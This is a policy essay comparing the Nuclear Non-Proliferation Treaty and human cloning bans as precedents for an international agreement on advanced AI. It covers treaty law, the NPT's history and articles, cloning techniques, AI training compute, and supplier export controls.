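# Human cloning bans and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as models for an agreement on advanced AI

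## How treaty bans work, and the three technologies compared here

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Human cloning has no equivalent global treaty. Some European states have a binding protocol against it, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005, and many countries have their own laws against it. Since 2023, several groups have drafted agreements that would limit or prohibit the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and people debating those drafts often cite the two older prohibitions as evidence of which technologies states can and cannot restrain.

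*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. The usual objection to the comparison is that nuclear bombs are one narrow class of weapon, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. That seems right, but drawing that lesson requires knowing how the nuclear policy works.

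No global treaty bans any form of human cloning, though comparisons with cloning often assume a worldwide ban. Much of the world bans reproductive cloning, which means creating a cloned embryo to produce a child. Several countries permit research cloning, in which scientists create the embryo for study or for its stem cells, with no intended pregnancy. *Stem Cell Statute in Jordan* summarises a survey of 50 countries, all of which barred reproductive cloning (45 by law, 5 by guideline) and 37 of which also barred research cloning. The survey covered only about a quarter of the world's states, and surveys of cloning policies tend to pick up countries that have one. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes a working group at UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, that was still worried in 2011 about developing countries with no rules on cloning. Australia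 has licensed research cloning since a change of law in 2006, according to The New Atlantis (2012), and the practice is also legal in the United Kingdom, according to *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer*.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for treaties. It entered into force in 1980 and does not apply to treaties that states concluded before then, so it does not formally cover the NPT. This makes little difference in practice because, as the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains, the drafters set out to write down customary law, i.e. rules that states already followed and accepted as binding.

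Negotiators first adopt a text, and governments then sign it. For most major treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the terms. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state becomes bound through ratification, a separate formal act that, for a treaty among many states, usually means depositing a document with an agreed custodian. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. A state that joins after others have negotiated and signed the treaty can accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

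Ratifying a treaty does not bind a state until the treaty enters into force, and the drafters set the conditions for that. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), the European protocol against cloning, required ratification by five states, at least four of them members of the Council (a human rights organisation separate from the European Union), and then a wait of just over three months. According to the Council's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025), Georgia supplied the fifth ratification in November 2000, and the protocol took effect on 1 March 2001. By November 2025 it had 24 parties. Nine more states, including France and Italy, had signed without ratifying, and Germany and the United Kingdom had never signed.

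A ban that needs few ratifications can take effect quickly, but it may bind only states that had no plans to do what it forbids. Some treaties therefore also require ratification by states in a certain category before they take effect.

A state can join a treaty without accepting all of it by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters the effect of particular provisions for that state. When Armenia ratified the parent convention of the cloning protocol in 2025, it reserved the right not to apply that convention's ban on choosing a child's sex, because Armenian law allows the choice to families that already have three children of the same sex. Drafters can prevent such exceptions by forbidding reservations. Even if they don't, the Vienna Convention rules out any reservation that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

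A party can also leave. Withdrawal from the cloning protocol takes effect a little over three months after notice. Where a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna rules permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then with at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 70, withdrawal ends a state's future duties but does not affect obligations and legal situations that arose while the treaty applied. This is the basis for arguing that a state that cheated while it was a party remains responsible after it leaves.

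The law of treaties provides few remedies against a party that breaks the rules while still bound by them. Under Article 60, a serious breach entitles the other parties, if they are unanimous, to suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or for everyone. If the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, each of them may suspend the treaty for itself. This is a sensible penalty under a trade agreement, but it comes close to defeating the purpose of a ban, because it can free the other states to build the same forbidden weapon as the violator. A ban meant to survive cheating needs its own provisions for inspection and punishment, which Article 60 allows.

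### The consent rule, and why outsiders are a problem

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state that has not consented to it. A legal commentary, *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. States would not be independent if a majority of them could make law for the rest.

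Many treaties can work well even if most countries stay out. Two countries can run an extradition agreement, for example, whether or not others join. A ban on a technology is different, because a country that hasn't joined can go on developing what the parties have given up without breaking any promise. The parties' restraint may even increase the benefit of staying out, because a weapon gives its owner a greater advantage when neighbouring countries have renounced it. Each government therefore has reason to ask who else is joining before it commits.

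How much damage one country outside a treaty can do depends on the technology. A cloned child born in a country that hasn't joined the European protocol would go against the protocol's purpose but wouldn't threaten anybody's security. A new nuclear-armed state changes its neighbours' security situation, though the treaty can still be worth keeping for the other members. Those who want to prohibit AI far more capable than humans fear that it could harm everyone regardless of who builds it. If they are right, one outside country able to build such AI could defeat the purpose of a ban.

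The consent rule has limits. An outsider can accept a particular obligation in writing (Article 35). A treaty's rule can also bind non-parties if it becomes customary law (Article 38), though that takes wide and consistent practice. Decisions of the UN Security Council can bind nearly every state, but only because nearly every state has consented to the UN Charter. A treaty is void if someone obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles (Article 52), but the article does not mention economic pressure. Article 34 does not stop the parties from making rules about their own dealings with outsiders. If they agree not to sell an outsider certain equipment, the duty falls on the sellers, who have consented to it.

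### Treaties, declarations and national laws

A declaration usually has even less force. According to the United Nations guide, states often choose the word to show that they are stating aspirations and do not intend to create obligations. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, and parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights may have become binding later as custom. To tell whether a declaration is binding, one has to look at what the states intended, which can be hard to establish.

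A treaty applies to governments, while a national statute applies to the scientists, doctors and companies who would do the forbidden thing. South Africa's National Health Act, quoted in *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, provides that "a person may not" engage in any activity, including nuclear transfer or embryo splitting, for the purpose of reproductive cloning. A law like this can carry a prison sentence, which a treaty by itself generally cannot. But it applies only within the country, and the parliament that passed it can change it with another vote, as Australia's did to allow research cloning. A government that has ratified a treaty is less free, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars it from using its own law to excuse a breach. The strongest arrangement is a treaty that obliges each government to pass and enforce a statute.

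### Enriched uranium and plutonium

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety whose atoms can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Operators turn the uranium into gas and pass it through centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Commercial power stations use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, according to The Conversation's *Nuclear weapons and Iran's uranium enrichment program*, which puts weapons-grade uranium at 80 percent or more. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that inspects civilian nuclear activity, puts the threshold at over 85 percent in *New Video*, about the inspection of a Dutch centrifuge plant. The figures differ because there is no sharp physical threshold. A bomb can work at much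 lower enrichment, but it will be larger and heavier.

The same machines serve both purposes. A country that has mastered centrifuges can rearrange them to make either reactor fuel or the 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that suffice for one bomb, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) explains. Most of the effort also comes early. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and suppose the plant loses none of the 7:

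| Enrichment step | Uranium-238 atoms the plant must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.7% to 4% | 825 |
| 4% to 20% | 140 |
| 20% to 60% | about 23 |
| 60% to 90% | about 4 |

Real plants lose some uranium-235, and engineers measure the work with a more complicated formula, but the pattern holds. The Indian newspaper Telangana Today likewise reports that going from 60 to 90 percent is easier than reaching 60. A state with a large stock of reactor fuel has thus done most of the enrichment work for a bomb, perhaps in good faith. This shortens its breakout time, which is how long it would need to get what the rules forbid once it decided to break them.

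The other route is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A separate chemical plant must then extract it from the used fuel, a step known as reprocessing. Under the IAEA's categories, as described in *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty*, "direct-use" material could go into a weapon without further enrichment or reprocessing, while "indirect-use" material would first need enrichment or time in a reactor.

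### Cloning by nuclear transfer

To clone an animal, scientists remove the nucleus from an egg and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell from the donor. If the egg then develops, the embryo has the donor's nuclear genes. Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, reports no scientific evidence that anyone has produced a human child this way.

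All of this laboratory work is the same for reproductive and research cloning. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would then place the embryo in a womb. In research cloning (also called therapeutic cloning), scientists instead harvest the embryo's stem cells, hoping to grow tissue that matches the patient. A government that allows only research cloning in effect bans implantation, and it may also limit how long the embryo can grow, as Australia does at fourteen days.

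Langlois points out that people who believe human life begins at fertilisation don't accept the distinction between research and reproductive cloning, because to them research cloning is already reproductive. Langlois also notes that most national bans refer specifically to nuclear transfer, so they don't cover newer techniques that could produce the same result.

### Training an AI model

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers or more, which start out random. During training, a computer runs a piece of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks such as programming, where they can reward good results.

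Compute, the amount of calculation involved, is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that the first stage of training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a specialised AI chip often used as a standard unit for counting computing capacity, can in theory perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. Ten thousand H100s would take about 17 days to complete this stage of training.

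Training an AI model produces a file of weights. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Training needs a lot of hardware and electricity, but the file is easy to move and hide. This is why, as Hatz describes, proposals that borrow from nuclear non-proliferation focus on the supply of advanced chips, by analogy with the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb.

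The AI proposals mostly concern systems above some level of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans at all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all of them. An inspector can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample, but cannot measure either of these levels in the same way. No agreed test for AGI exists, and a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

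### Three questions for each regime

For each prohibition, we can ask exactly what it forbids, who checks compliance, and what happens to outsiders and violators. The exact wording matters because a nuclear power programme, a stem-cell laboratory and an ordinary AI company all carry out most of the steps that lead to what is forbidden. Inspectors can check only the steps that leave traces they can find. Outsiders and violators need separate answers because a state that never joined has broken no promise, and a state that leaves under an exit clause may claim that it hasn't either.

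## 1945 to 1970: the bargain written into the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the head of a federal electricity agency, produced a plan to put atomic energy under international control. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most to shape it. He and the other advisers expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and they wanted rules in place before other countries caught up.

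### International ownership

The Acheson-Lilienthal group rejected the simplest ban, a promise not to build bombs, checked by inspectors. Countries would still mine uranium and run reactors for peaceful reasons, and inspectors would have to work out which owners of lawful plants planned to build bombs. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* instead proposes making the activities themselves illegal, because it is much easier to spot an operation that should not exist at all.

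The group therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority to take charge of all dangerous nuclear activities. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium (another metal from which reactors can make bomb material). It would do all the mining and run the refineries, the plants that enrich uranium and the large reactors that make plutonium. It would also research atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of any new route to a bomb. Countries and companies could still run small research reactors, and later power stations, under licence. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, mixed with other material to make it hard to use in a weapon.

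Under this plan, an enrichment plant that did not belong to the Authority would be proof of a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its own soil. But this would put plants that could make bomb material in countries that had none. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, guessed that a country that seized such a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, compared with several years if it started from nothing.

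Governments would also have lost a lot of sovereignty, because an international body would have decided whose mines to work and where to build power plants. The group admitted that it had no ready answers to such questions. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, suggest reconsidering an international monopoly for AI. Like the 1946 group, they think a monopoly would allow less invasive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty.

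### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, spoke to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His plan kept international ownership and added penalties, fixed in advance, for possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants and similar offences (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

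Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto sanctions. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic violations, arguing that a violator might finish a bomb while the Council was still debating. Delegates privately called this "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

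Baruch also proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control and punishment was working. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to a press report from that month, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, parties to the Soviet draft would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy all existing stocks within three months and pass laws with severe penalties within six.

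In February 1947, Gromyko explained the Soviet objections to the American plan in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He argued that the plan served a desire for a monopoly on atomic production, and that it put off the prohibition of atomic weapons indefinitely while the United States went on making them and using them to pressure other countries. He also objected to giving an international authority the right to own and manage atomic plants. Removing the veto, he said, violated the Charter and treated the great powers as likely cheats from the outset.

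Gromyko accepted some inspection. By then Moscow agreed that an inspection body could make everyday decisions by majority vote, as long as any sanctions went through the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. It had come to this position late. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned in October 1946 that the country appeared to oppose all verification, and Stalin approved a call for permanent international control a month later.

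Either order of steps left one side exposed. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its mines and unfinished plants while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement then collapsed, only the United States would have a nuclear arsenal. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured the American government that a breakdown during the transition would leave the United States in a favourable position. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without being able to tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The United States was also rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and relied on the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history.

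In principle, the two governments could have divided disarmament and inspection into small matching steps, and the Acheson-Lilienthal group had left the schedule open for negotiation. The veto was harder to compromise on, because a great power either could block its own punishment or could not.

The commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss's New York Herald Tribune report, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946), described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left. That was too hopeful, because Gromyko was still demanding a ban on atomic weapons before any controls were set up. The plan went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and by early 1947 it had effectively failed.

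The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a better order of steps. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American weapons either. The two sides did disagree about sequence, but the disagreement may also have given each a respectable reason to refuse an agreement it did not want.

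### Atoms for Peace and the founding of the IAEA

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, which ended the chance to put the whole nuclear industry under a single international owner before a second country had the bomb. A US intelligence report earlier that year had given mid-1953 as the most likely date, according to Carl Robichaud's history of non-proliferation in the magazine Asterisk. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952.

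Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace Speech*, told the UN General Assembly that knowledge of nuclear weapons would eventually reach other countries, possibly all of them. He proposed that governments with nuclear material donate some of it to a new international agency, which would guard the material and share it out for medicine, agriculture and electricity. He conceded that the first contributions would be small, but pointed out that the scheme could begin without agreement on worldwide inspection, the subject on which the Baruch Plan had failed.

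Moscow was sceptical at first but joined the negotiations. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) records that 82 states took part in the final conference and that 70 signed the founding statute on 26 October 1956. The International Atomic Energy Agency came into being when the statute took effect on 29 July 1957.

The agency was much weaker than the Authority of 1946. Article II of the IAEA statute charges it with spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensuring, "so far as it is able", that help it provides, requests or supervises is not used for military purposes. The statute gave inspectors no general right to examine what a country had built for itself. India and other developing countries, with Soviet support, had resisted safeguards during the negotiations.

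The bank of nuclear material never became important, because supplier countries preferred to deal directly with their customers. That trade spread the means of making bombs. Robichaud writes that many countries were soon planning or building plants that could make bomb fuel, and that American sharing under Atoms for Peace sped this up. From the 1950s a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons, with Sweden, Canada and Australia among the first.

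### The Irish resolution and Kennedy's forecast

In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began to press the United Nations for a more limited agreement. Countries with nuclear weapons would promise not to pass them on, and the others would promise not to acquire them. The General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution containing both promises in December 1961. The resolution avoided the dispute of 1946 because it didn't ask any country to disarm first. Its two promises became the core of the NPT.

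Fear that many more states would acquire nuclear weapons made the idea urgent. At a press conference on 21 March 1963, Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970, instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He then imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world with as many as 25. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen without one, though writers often quote his numbers as a failed prediction.

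The numbers drew on a secret study by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. According to Robichaud's article, it named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built one, though not all by that date. The study was a fair guide to which countries were able and tempted to build a bomb. Forecasters of the period were wrong mainly because they assumed that any country able to build one would. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation.

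### The negotiation, 1965 to 1968

Serious talks began in Geneva in 1965. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but neither wanted more nuclear states, including among its own allies. The main obstacle was West Germany. Washington had been promoting a NATO nuclear force of missile ships with crews from several countries. Kennedy had described it in 1963 as a response to a European request, not as something American security required. Moscow thought the force would give West Germans a share in controlling nuclear weapons, and would not sign a treaty that permitted it.

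By the end of 1966 the United States had in effect dropped its plan for a jointly owned NATO nuclear fleet, and it could agree on wording with the Soviet Union. The treaty forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, which rules out such a fleet. It does not mention weapons that stay under American control on an ally's territory, so the United States could keep its bombs in West Germany.

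The United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts in August 1967, with the article on inspection still blank. Members of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, already had their own inspectors and did not want to replace them with the IAEA's. The final text lets states make inspection agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group. Countries without nuclear weapons also won changes, including a stronger promise of access to peaceful technology, an article on disarmament and a term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

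### What the articles require

*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, gives the treaty's full text. The treaty has only eleven articles, which divide the parties into nuclear-weapon states and all others.

Articles I and II contain the basic prohibition. Nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire them. Non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive, make or otherwise acquire them, or seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", because a device for digging a canal would work equally well as a bomb. In return, Article V promised that nuclear-weapon states would provide any benefits of peaceful explosions cheaply, without charging for research.

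These articles have gaps. A nuclear-weapon state may still help another nuclear-weapon state build weapons, as the United States helps Britain. The treaty also does not define "manufacture". It does not forbid enriching uranium or holding a large stock of plutonium, so a state without nuclear weapons can come very close to a bomb without clearly breaking Article II.

**Article III** requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards (the accounting and inspection that check for diversion to weapons) on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. This went far beyond the IAEA's original task because it includes material and plants that the country produced itself. The nuclear-weapon states accept no such duty. The treaty leaves the inspection rules to the separate agreements, which must enter into force within eighteen months of the start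 of negotiations.

The second paragraph of Article III is the treaty's main rule about states that have not joined it. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for making or processing bomb-usable material, to *any* non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material concerned is under safeguards.

A weakness of the rule was that countries outside the treaty could import nuclear goods under looser inspection terms than parties to it. A party had to open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection, while an outsider had to accept safeguards only on its imports and on material that passed through imported equipment. The outsider could also run a separate, home-built plant with no inspectors. Suppliers later tightened their terms, but the treaty did not require them to.

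Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes if they comply with Articles I and II. Parties also agree to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with special regard to developing countries. These terms gave states without nuclear weapons a practical benefit in return for accepting inspections. Because the right has no explicit exception for enrichment or reprocessing, the article also encouraged the spread of machines and skills that shorten breakout time.

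Article VI obliges every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. It sets no deadline and does not require the negotiations to succeed. Of these parties, only the nuclear-weapon states had nuclear arsenals to negotiate about.

**Article VIII** makes the treaty very hard to amend. A majority of all parties must vote for an amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's governing board. The same groups must then ratify it before it takes effect, and even then it binds only the states that ratify it. Any one nuclear-weapon state can therefore block an amendment. The article also provides for a conference after five years to review how the treaty is working, and for further ones at five-year intervals if a majority wants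 them.

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, whose first test was in October 1964. A country that tests a bomb after the cut-off is still a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and can join only by giving the bomb up. The drafters set the cut-off so that no country could gain legal recognition as a nuclear-weapon state by building a bomb later.

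Under the same article, the treaty could take effect only after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other signatories had ratified it. Unlike the European cloning protocol, the NPT therefore could not start without the states that mattered most to it, the two largest nuclear powers. It did not need France or China, and took effect without them on 5 March 1970.

Article X allows a party to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events", related to the subject of the treaty, have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the Security Council, and describe the events. The withdrawing state judges its own reasons, and the article gives the Council no power to refuse. The treaty also does not require a departing state to return equipment it acquired as a member. North Korea later invoked Article X.

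Article X also called for a conference after 25 years, at which a simple majority of the parties would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, which ended the power non-nuclear states had held over its renewal.

### Why so many states accepted unequal terms

The nuclear-weapon states gave up little. They promised to share civilian technology that they were already selling, to hold talks, and not to spread weapons that they mostly preferred to keep to themselves. In return they got a legal barrier against new nuclear rivals. The other states gave up a weapon that might one day protect them and accepted inspectors whom the nuclear powers did not have to admit. Judged only by who may own nuclear weapons, the treaty was a poor deal for the states without them.

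For most of these states, however, the alternative to an unequal treaty was not an equal one but a world in which neighbours might build bombs and they might have to follow. A country that did not want the bomb lost little by renouncing it, and in return its neighbours renounced it too, under inspection. Robichaud similarly argues that states ratified the NPT and joined regional nuclear-free zones to show their neighbours that they were not seeking the bomb, and so avoid an arms race that none of them wanted. Latin American countries had created the first of these zones in 1967. The treaty also left in place the protection that some countries had from a nuclear-armed ally.

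This explains why membership grew quickly, from 46 states at first to 91 by 1975. The states that found the promise easiest to make joined first, so the number of members was a poor measure of how much the treaty restrained anybody. France and China stayed out, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, some of which had active weapons programmes.

### India's objection

India had taken part in the Geneva negotiations and was the most prominent critic of the result. Its diplomats argued that proliferation had two forms, the spread of weapons to new countries and the growth of existing arsenals, and that the treaty firmly prohibited only the spread. In 1965 India and seven other non-aligned countries had persuaded the General Assembly to endorse an "acceptable balance" of obligations between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. India did not think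 the final text provided one. The treaty required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, denied those countries their own peaceful nuclear explosions, and set no date for disarmament.

India also faced a threat from China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later. The treaty's cut-off date allowed China to join as a nuclear-weapon state at any time but permanently barred India from doing so. The treaty contains no promise to defend a state that gives up nuclear weapons, or even not to attack it with them. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain offered to seek help through the Security Council for any non-nuclear party facing nuclear attack, but any permanent member could veto this help.

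India abstained when the General Assembly voted on the treaty and then refused to sign, arguing that the treaty was unfair. That argument was partly self-interested, because refusing left India free to build a bomb, which it later did. But India was right that Article VI, on disarmament, required little. By Robichaud's count, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended.

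### What the treaty leaves out

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state but not a nuclear weapon. This has mattered less than one might expect, because inspectors account for the uranium and plutonium that any bomb needs and so do not have to identify a finished bomb. A ban can work without a precise definition of the forbidden object if the object depends on an ingredient that inspectors can measure.

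The treaty also has no secretariat of its own. The governments of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union keep the official documents, and the IAEA handles inspections under its own statute. Between review conferences, the parties have no permanent body in which to respond to a breach or a withdrawal. The IAEA verifies what happens to nuclear material but has no authority to judge whether a nuclear-weapon state has negotiated in good faith.

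The treaty also sets no penalty for breaking it. Baruch had made punishment central to the 1946 plan, but the NPT does not even name a body to decide whether a violation has occurred. In practice the IAEA's governing board decides, and it can cut off the agency's help to a violator and report it to the Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but its permanent members are the same five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and each has a veto. The United States therefore kept the bombs it had refused to give up in 1946, and the Soviet Union kept the veto it had refused to give up then.

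## 1970 to 1995: countries outside the treaty and what brought most of them in

When the NPT took effect in 1970, eight countries that had nuclear weapons, or might soon be able to build them, were outside it and had no duties under it. Its members could control only what they sold to these countries, which ones they promised to defend and which ones they stopped helping. By 1998 five of the eight had joined.

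| Country | Nuclear weapons | Joined the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| France | First test in 1960 | 1992, as a nuclear-weapon state |
| China | First test in 1964 | 1992, as a nuclear-weapon state |
| South Africa | Built six bombs, then dismantled them | 1991 |
| Argentina | None | 1995 |
| Brazil | None | 1998 |
| Israel | Since about 1967, never officially confirmed | Never |
| India | Tests in 1974 and 1998 | Never |
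| Pakistan | Tests in 1998 | Never |

### Supplier rules before and after India's test

The export rule in Article III covers equipment "especially designed" for making bomb material, but the treaty doesn't list it. A country that read the phrase broadly would lose orders to one that read it narrowly, so in 1971 a group of exporting countries began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree on what the phrase covered. In 1974 the group, known as the Zangger Committee, published a "trigger list" of nuclear goods, so called because an order for anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards.

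On 18 May 1974, a few months before the list came out, India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. The explosion did not violate the NPT because India had never joined. According to Asterisk, the CIA then listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear weapons.

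The Zangger Committee could not deal with this problem alone, because it interpreted a treaty that France, a major exporter, had refused to sign. In 1975 seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting separately in London, and these meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country could take part without belonging to the NPT, because participation depended on what it could sell. In guidelines published in 1978, the group went further than the treaty by asking members to restrain sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, even under safeguards. The guidelines are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

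Suppliers have a reason to coordinate like this. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that without a cartel to regulate nuclear transfers, more sellers enter the market and competition grows. Sellers can compete by asking buyers for fewer guarantees. In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. American pressure helped stop both French sales. The German deal went ahead under safeguards, but Brazil never received most of what it ordered.

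Pakistan found another way around the rules. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company, took centrifuge designs home in 1975. Pakistani agents then bought the parts separately from European firms. The trigger list covered enrichment equipment only in general terms, so a seller could point out that a valve or a steel tube had ordinary industrial uses. The Zangger Committee added a detailed list of centrifuge parts in 1984, when Pakistan was already enriching uranium.

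The early supplier rules look weak in hindsight. In a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) on American non-proliferation policy, the historian Jayita Sarkar points to two problems: much nuclear technology has civilian uses, and supplier governments and their companies were eager to sell it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group didn't hold a full meeting between 1978 and 1991. Still, the rules made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, which gave other governments more time to notice the attempt.

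In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group's members agreed not to make new sales of trigger-list goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it accepted safeguards on *all* its nuclear activities. The treaty already required this of its non-nuclear-weapon members, so the change largely removed the looser inspection terms that outsiders had enjoyed since 1970.

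### South Korea and Taiwan: the threat to withdraw protection

Export rules can limit a country's ability to build a bomb, but its alliances also affect whether it wants one. The United States had promised to protect West Germany and Japan, which joined the NPT in 1975 and 1976. Asterisk calls these arrangements transactional, because allies had to give up nuclear ambitions to get protection from either superpower. The Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions among its own allies.

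An American promise to defend an ally discourages it from seeking nuclear weapons only if the ally believes the promise. In 1971 the Nixon administration withdrew about 20,000 of its roughly 60,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant. After India's nuclear test, American officials examined such purchases more closely. They threatened to block finance for a South Korean power reactor and to reconsider the alliance. South Korea, which had signed the NPT in 1968, ratified it in April 1975 and gave up the French plant early in 1976.

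In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Hal Brands asks how much of the restraint in West Germany and South Korea came from the American guarantee and how much from the troops stationed there. The South Korean case suggests that the troops mattered a great deal. When Nixon withdrew them, Park began seeking a nuclear weapon even though the guarantee remained in force.

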